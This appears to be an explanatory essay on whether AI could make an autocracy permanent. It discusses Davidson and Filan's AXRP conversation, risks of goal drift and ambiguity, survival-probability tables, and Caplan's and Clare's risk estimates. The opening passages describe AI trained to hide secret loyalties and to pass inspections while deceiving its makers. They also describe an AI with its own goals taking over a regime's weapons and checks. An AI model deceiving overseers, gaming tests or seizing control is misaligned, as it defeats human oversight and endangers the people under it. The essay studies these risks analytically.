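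Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, hoped that this danger would deter some people. If an AI company can train a system to hide its loyalty from everyone else, its leaders should worry that the system is hiding something from them too. Filan suggested that even a one-in-twenty chance of this might be too much for an executive who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson wasn't convinced, because a system can pass a test much more easily if it has been trained to pass it. The company could train its AI to pass outside inspections but keep its own, stricter tests out of the training. If the AI could not cheat on those, its makers would have some reason to trust it. He accepted that plotters would have to put their AI into the armed forces quickly, before a rival company's AI got there, and that a company worried about misalignment might hesitate to do this.

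The risk of losing control to an AI system is a good reason for a would-be dictator to stop, but it should reassure the public less. Losing control would end the ruler's regime without necessarily freeing anyone. An AI system with its own goals could use the same copies, checks and weapons to preserve those goals, and it might care even less than the dictator did about the people under it.

The AI might also lose control of its own machinery. Davidson expects a future military to consist of hundreds of different AI systems running many kinds of equipment, and thinks it might be very hard for one system to ensure it could command them all. He raised this as an obstacle to a coup by a company, but a permanent regime would have the same problem each time it replaced its weapons.

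### Rulers may change their minds

A dictator also has to decide whether anyone may change the AI's goals later. If he keeps this power for himself, he may change his mind as he grows older, or someone might persuade him, threaten him or imitate his voice. If he leaves the power to a successor, the successor may reform the regime, as Gorbachev did. If he gives it up entirely, he can't correct his own mistakes, even if he comes to regret an order that once seemed sensible.

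Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that some rulers would give up the power to change the system anyway. A dictator who distrusts his heirs may prefer a system that none of them can alter. In an intermediate arrangement, the AI could accept a change only if a copy of the ruler's mind, saved when he took power, agreed that it was consistent with his original aims. This would stop most drift, but it would also prevent the ruler from making changes that his younger self would reject.

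The possibility that rulers will change their minds is a weak objection to the claim that a permanent regime is feasible, because one ruler willing to be bound would be enough to show that it is. It is a much better reason to expect most regimes to change eventually. Rulers have usually wanted to stay free to change course, and few would hand final authority to a machine while they were alive. They might be more willing to let it take over at their death, because they would then give up nothing.

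### Stored goals may be unclear

A goal can be preserved word for word and still be unclear in circumstances nobody foresaw. Filan's example was the American constitution, which lets Congress raise an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. Preserving the text perfectly would not settle whether an air force is allowed. A dictator's order to preserve the nation would raise much harder questions if most of its people one day lived on other planets or as computer programs.

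Davidson and Filan also discussed what an automated army should do if California tried to secede from the United States illegally but with wide support in the rest of the country. At present, a power struggle would probably decide this. An automated army would act on whatever its designers had built into it, even if they had never thought about secession. Davidson argued that the designers can't avoid giving some answer, because an army that does nothing also affects the outcome.

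The richer record described by Finnveden and his co-authors is meant to handle such questions. The institution could consult a model of the founder's mind about what he would probably have wanted, much as it could consult him if he were alive. Davidson notes that AI can already work with vague instructions, such as to assume that judges are acting in good faith. But two faithful copies of the founder's mind might reach different conclusions after hearing different evidence, so the institution would need a rule for choosing between them.

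Ambiguity in the AI's orders would usually affect what the regime did more than whether it survived. People would be no freer under one reading than under another. The ambiguity would threaten the regime only if systems with different readings fought each other, or if one reading let the people choose their own government.

### Shocks that nobody planned for

A regime that lasts for thousands of years will face events its founders never imagined. Someone planning a permanent empire in the year 1000 would not have prepared for gunpowder, let alone nuclear weapons or computers. The regime's AI might contain a flaw that nobody could find with the methods available when it was built, and if the whole regime ran on copies of one system, every copy would have the flaw. Davidson points out that a new testing method could expose a hidden loyalty years after an AI was trained, if someone had kept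 a copy of it.

Defenders reply that a world regime could control what is invented. Gunpowder and computers surprised past rulers because people were free to work on them, or because other countries developed them. A regime that controlled every laboratory and chip factory could forbid dangerous research, or let only its own AI do it. It could also spread copies of its AI widely enough for some to survive an earthquake or a large volcanic eruption.

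This is a good answer to inventions by opponents but a weaker one to the regime's own mistakes. An isolated government with no critics may repeat a small error for centuries. Orwell similarly thought that dictators made enormous mistakes when nobody could restrain them. AI critics could help, but the regime would have to let them report failing policies without letting them question its goals.

### How small the yearly risk has to be

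Lasting a thousand years requires a very low chance of collapse in each year. If the chance is always *p*, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

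Past monarchies had a risk of about 2% of ending in any given year. For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be 200 times lower. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be below one in a million per year.

The regime also has to fix nearly all its weaknesses. Suppose it has a 1% yearly risk of ending, divided equally among revolt, splits among insiders, succession and change of values. If technology removes the first three and leaves the fourth unchanged, the yearly risk falls to 0.25%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 8%.

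These calculations can make permanence look too unlikely, because nobody knows the true yearly risk. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about nuclear war. Experts can put the chance of a nuclear war next year at 1% without believing that the chance over the next hundred years is above 50%, because their 1% reflects uncertainty about the world rather than the known bias of a coin tossed every year.

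Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI does nothing for a regime's stability, so that its yearly risk of losing power is 1%, and a 10% chance that AI reduces the risk to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it has a 90% chance of lasting that long if AI reduces the risk. Applying the average yearly risk, about 0.9%, to every year would give a chance of only about 0.01%.

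Nearly all of this 9% comes from the possibility that AI works as the lock-in report describes. The history of past regimes can show the yearly risk without such technology, but it provides very little evidence about how likely the technology is to work.

### A world regime and a country among rivals

A single country faces dangers that a world regime does not. Suppose both have a 0.01% chance each year of failing for internal reasons, and the country also has a 0.1% chance each year of losing a major war. The world regime would then have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, and the country a 33% chance. Losing a major war once in a thousand years, on average, is not pessimistic by historical standards, although nuclear weapons may have made great powers much less likely to be conquered.

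Rivals would also force the country to keep improving its AI, and each new system might have slightly different goals from the one before. If each replacement had a 0.1% chance of changing the goals without anyone noticing, a country that replaced its AI once a year would have only a 37% chance of keeping its original goals for a thousand years. A world regime that could wait a century between replacements would have a 99% chance of keeping its goals for that long.

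The country could slow down and rely on its nuclear weapons, but this would be safe only while rivals' technology couldn't overcome them. It might also make a deal with stronger countries. Davidson thinks a fairly weak autocracy could make itself permanent this way, even if the other country, such as the United States, held most of the military power. The stronger country might care more about raw materials or a peaceful border than about freeing anyone.

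Many would-be dictators can try to entrench their rule over a country, while only one group at a time can control the world. 80,000 Hours points out that a government wouldn't have to invent the necessary AI, because it could buy, copy or steal it later. So even if any particular national regime is less likely to last than a world regime, the chance that at least one national regime lasts could be higher.

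### Caplan's and Clare's estimates

Two writers have estimated the risk of a lasting autocracy, using different definitions. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, and he repeated the estimate on Econlib.

Caplan also said how his estimate would change under certain conditions, in a passage reproduced by 80,000 Hours:

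| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ partly by definition, since a world government can hardly exist alongside two hundred independent countries. The 25% is more informative, because it shows that Caplan thought a united world would probably avoid lasting totalitarianism but still face a very large risk of it. Together with his overall 5%, it also implies that he saw at most about a one-in-five chance of the world becoming a single country. None of the conditions involves AI, and he wrote long before the recent progress in it.

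Stephen Clare's estimate in the 80,000 Hours article covers roughly the next century and multiplies three factors:

- a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it for that purpose;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3%, or roughly one in 330. Clare says he is quite uncertain about all three numbers.

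Doubling any one factor doubles the result. But the first two can rise only fourfold before they reach 100%, while the third can rise twentyfold, so the third can move the result most:

| Change to Clare's figures | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| The technology is certain to make entrenchment possible | 1.25% |
| Someone is certain to try | 1.25% |
| Both of these | 5% |
| The chance of success is 25% | 1.6% |
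| The chance of success is 50% | 3.1% |

Clare gives a low chance of success because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and prevent countless later changes that could threaten the regime. He also expects the rest of the world to try hard to stop such a dictator, so his estimate would be too low if people took it as a reason to do nothing.

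The 5% is the chance of both defeating rival countries and staying in power afterwards. It could combine a 20% chance of defeating them with a 25% chance of then staying in power, or a 6% chance with an 83% chance. Someone who accepted the lock-in report's case might choose 6% and 83%, and so think that nearly all the difficulty lay in defeating rival countries.

Clare's figure also seems to leave out entrenchment in a single country, because the third factor requires a decisive advantage over rivals. Yet he lists single-country entrenchment as a possible route, and perhaps the most likely one. His views therefore seem to imply a higher chance than his figure that some large country becomes permanently totalitarian.

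Clare's second factor looks low compared with Davidson's opinion that very many people want more power and that some of them will control powerful AI. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he called the number "very made up". Clare's first two factors imply only about a 6% chance that anyone, anywhere, will both have the technology for permanent rule and try to use it. Both estimates can be right, because a coup is much easier than permanent rule, but Davidson seems to expect more people to try.

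Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's 0.3%. The agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because Clare had read Caplan and expects most of the danger to come from AI, which might make this century much more dangerous than the average one. According to the version of Clare's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours had already revised it once in response to feedback and could easily change its views again.
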